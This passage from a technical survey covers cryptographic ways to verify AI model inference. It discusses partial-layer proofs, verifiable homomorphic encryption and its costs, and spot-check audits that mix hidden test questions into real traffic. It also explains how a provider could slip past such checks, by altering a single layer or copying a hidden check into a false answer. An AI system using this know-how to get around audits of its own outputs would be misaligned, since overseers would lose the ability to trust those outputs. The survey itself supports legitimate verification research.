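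Partial checks need even less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a proof that opens a single path of values through the network. This proof takes about 12 milliseconds to check but gives a weaker guarantee. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only some layers, on models of up to 70 billion weights. A provider that replaced the whole model would change every layer, so a proof of one random layer would normally expose the replacement. If the provider altered only one of 80 layers, a random sample of eight would miss the change nine times out of ten.

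For oversight, the commitment has to cover the same weights that the auditor tested, because a proof about different weights adds little to the audit. The commitment could also include the misuse filter, so that a regulator could confirm, without reading the prompt, that an answer had gone through it. This is an inference from what the proofs can express, since none of these systems has done it for a misuse filter.

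### Proofs about encrypted computation

The proofs in the table require a server that can read the prompt. Verifiable FHE combines a proof with encryption, for example by proving that the server performed every operation on the ciphertexts correctly. This is slow because the proof has to cover all the extra arithmetic of FHE. In Zama's *Verifiable FHE Bootstrapping using SNARKs*, proving a single TFHE bootstrap took about 20 minutes. At that rate, proving the 1,072 bootstraps that Kanpak and Unat need for one GPT-2 token would take about 15 days, and those are CKKS bootstraps, which are larger. Deo and Thibault's *Verifiable Bootstrapping from Lattice-based Folding* (2026) makes the proofs smaller, but they take much longer to produce and check.

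The server can instead construct the proof under encryption, so that the proof covers the original calculation and not the operations on ciphertexts. *Lasagne* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes 6 to 12 minutes on one processor core for a calculation with about a million steps, compared with more than two hours for an earlier system, Phalanx. *Laminate* (Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the time much further. In measurements added in October 2026, the server took 21 to 33 times as long as with FHE alone and produced proofs of about 53 megabytes. A variant with larger proofs took 10 to 14 times as long.

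Their test calculation had about 17 billion additions and multiplications, roughly what Llama-3-8B needs for one token. But both systems work with BGV and BFV, not the CKKS scheme that encrypted language models use. If the same ratios held for Bel-0, which nobody has shown, a 1,000-token answer would cost between $52 and $172 instead of $5.20, and each token would take 6 to 19 seconds. The method is also new enough to contain serious mistakes. In May 2026, Peshawaria and colleagues corrected a flaw in their earlier design that would have let a server forge proofs.

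Progress is faster on single operations. *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* reports proofs of at most 250 kilobytes, which take seconds to generate for fairly small matrices. Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in a language model, but a proof for the whole model would also have to cover softmax, the other nonlinear functions and bootstrapping.

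Until full proofs require less computation, users could rely on spot checks, which encryption makes more effective. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) argues that techniques such as FHE and MPC can allow verification with little computation. For example, a user could mix real questions with test questions for which an auditor had already published the model's exact answers. The server cannot tell them apart, so it cannot run the correct model only on the test questions. If it used a cheaper model for a tenth of all requests, 30 test questions would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting the substitution.

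This would expose a provider that often cheats to save money, but probably not one that tampers with a single important answer. More compact schemes hide a check inside the same ciphertext as the real data. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) examines attacks on these schemes. Such attacks are hard to prevent because FHE lets a server run any program on hidden data, including one that copies the hidden check into a false answer.
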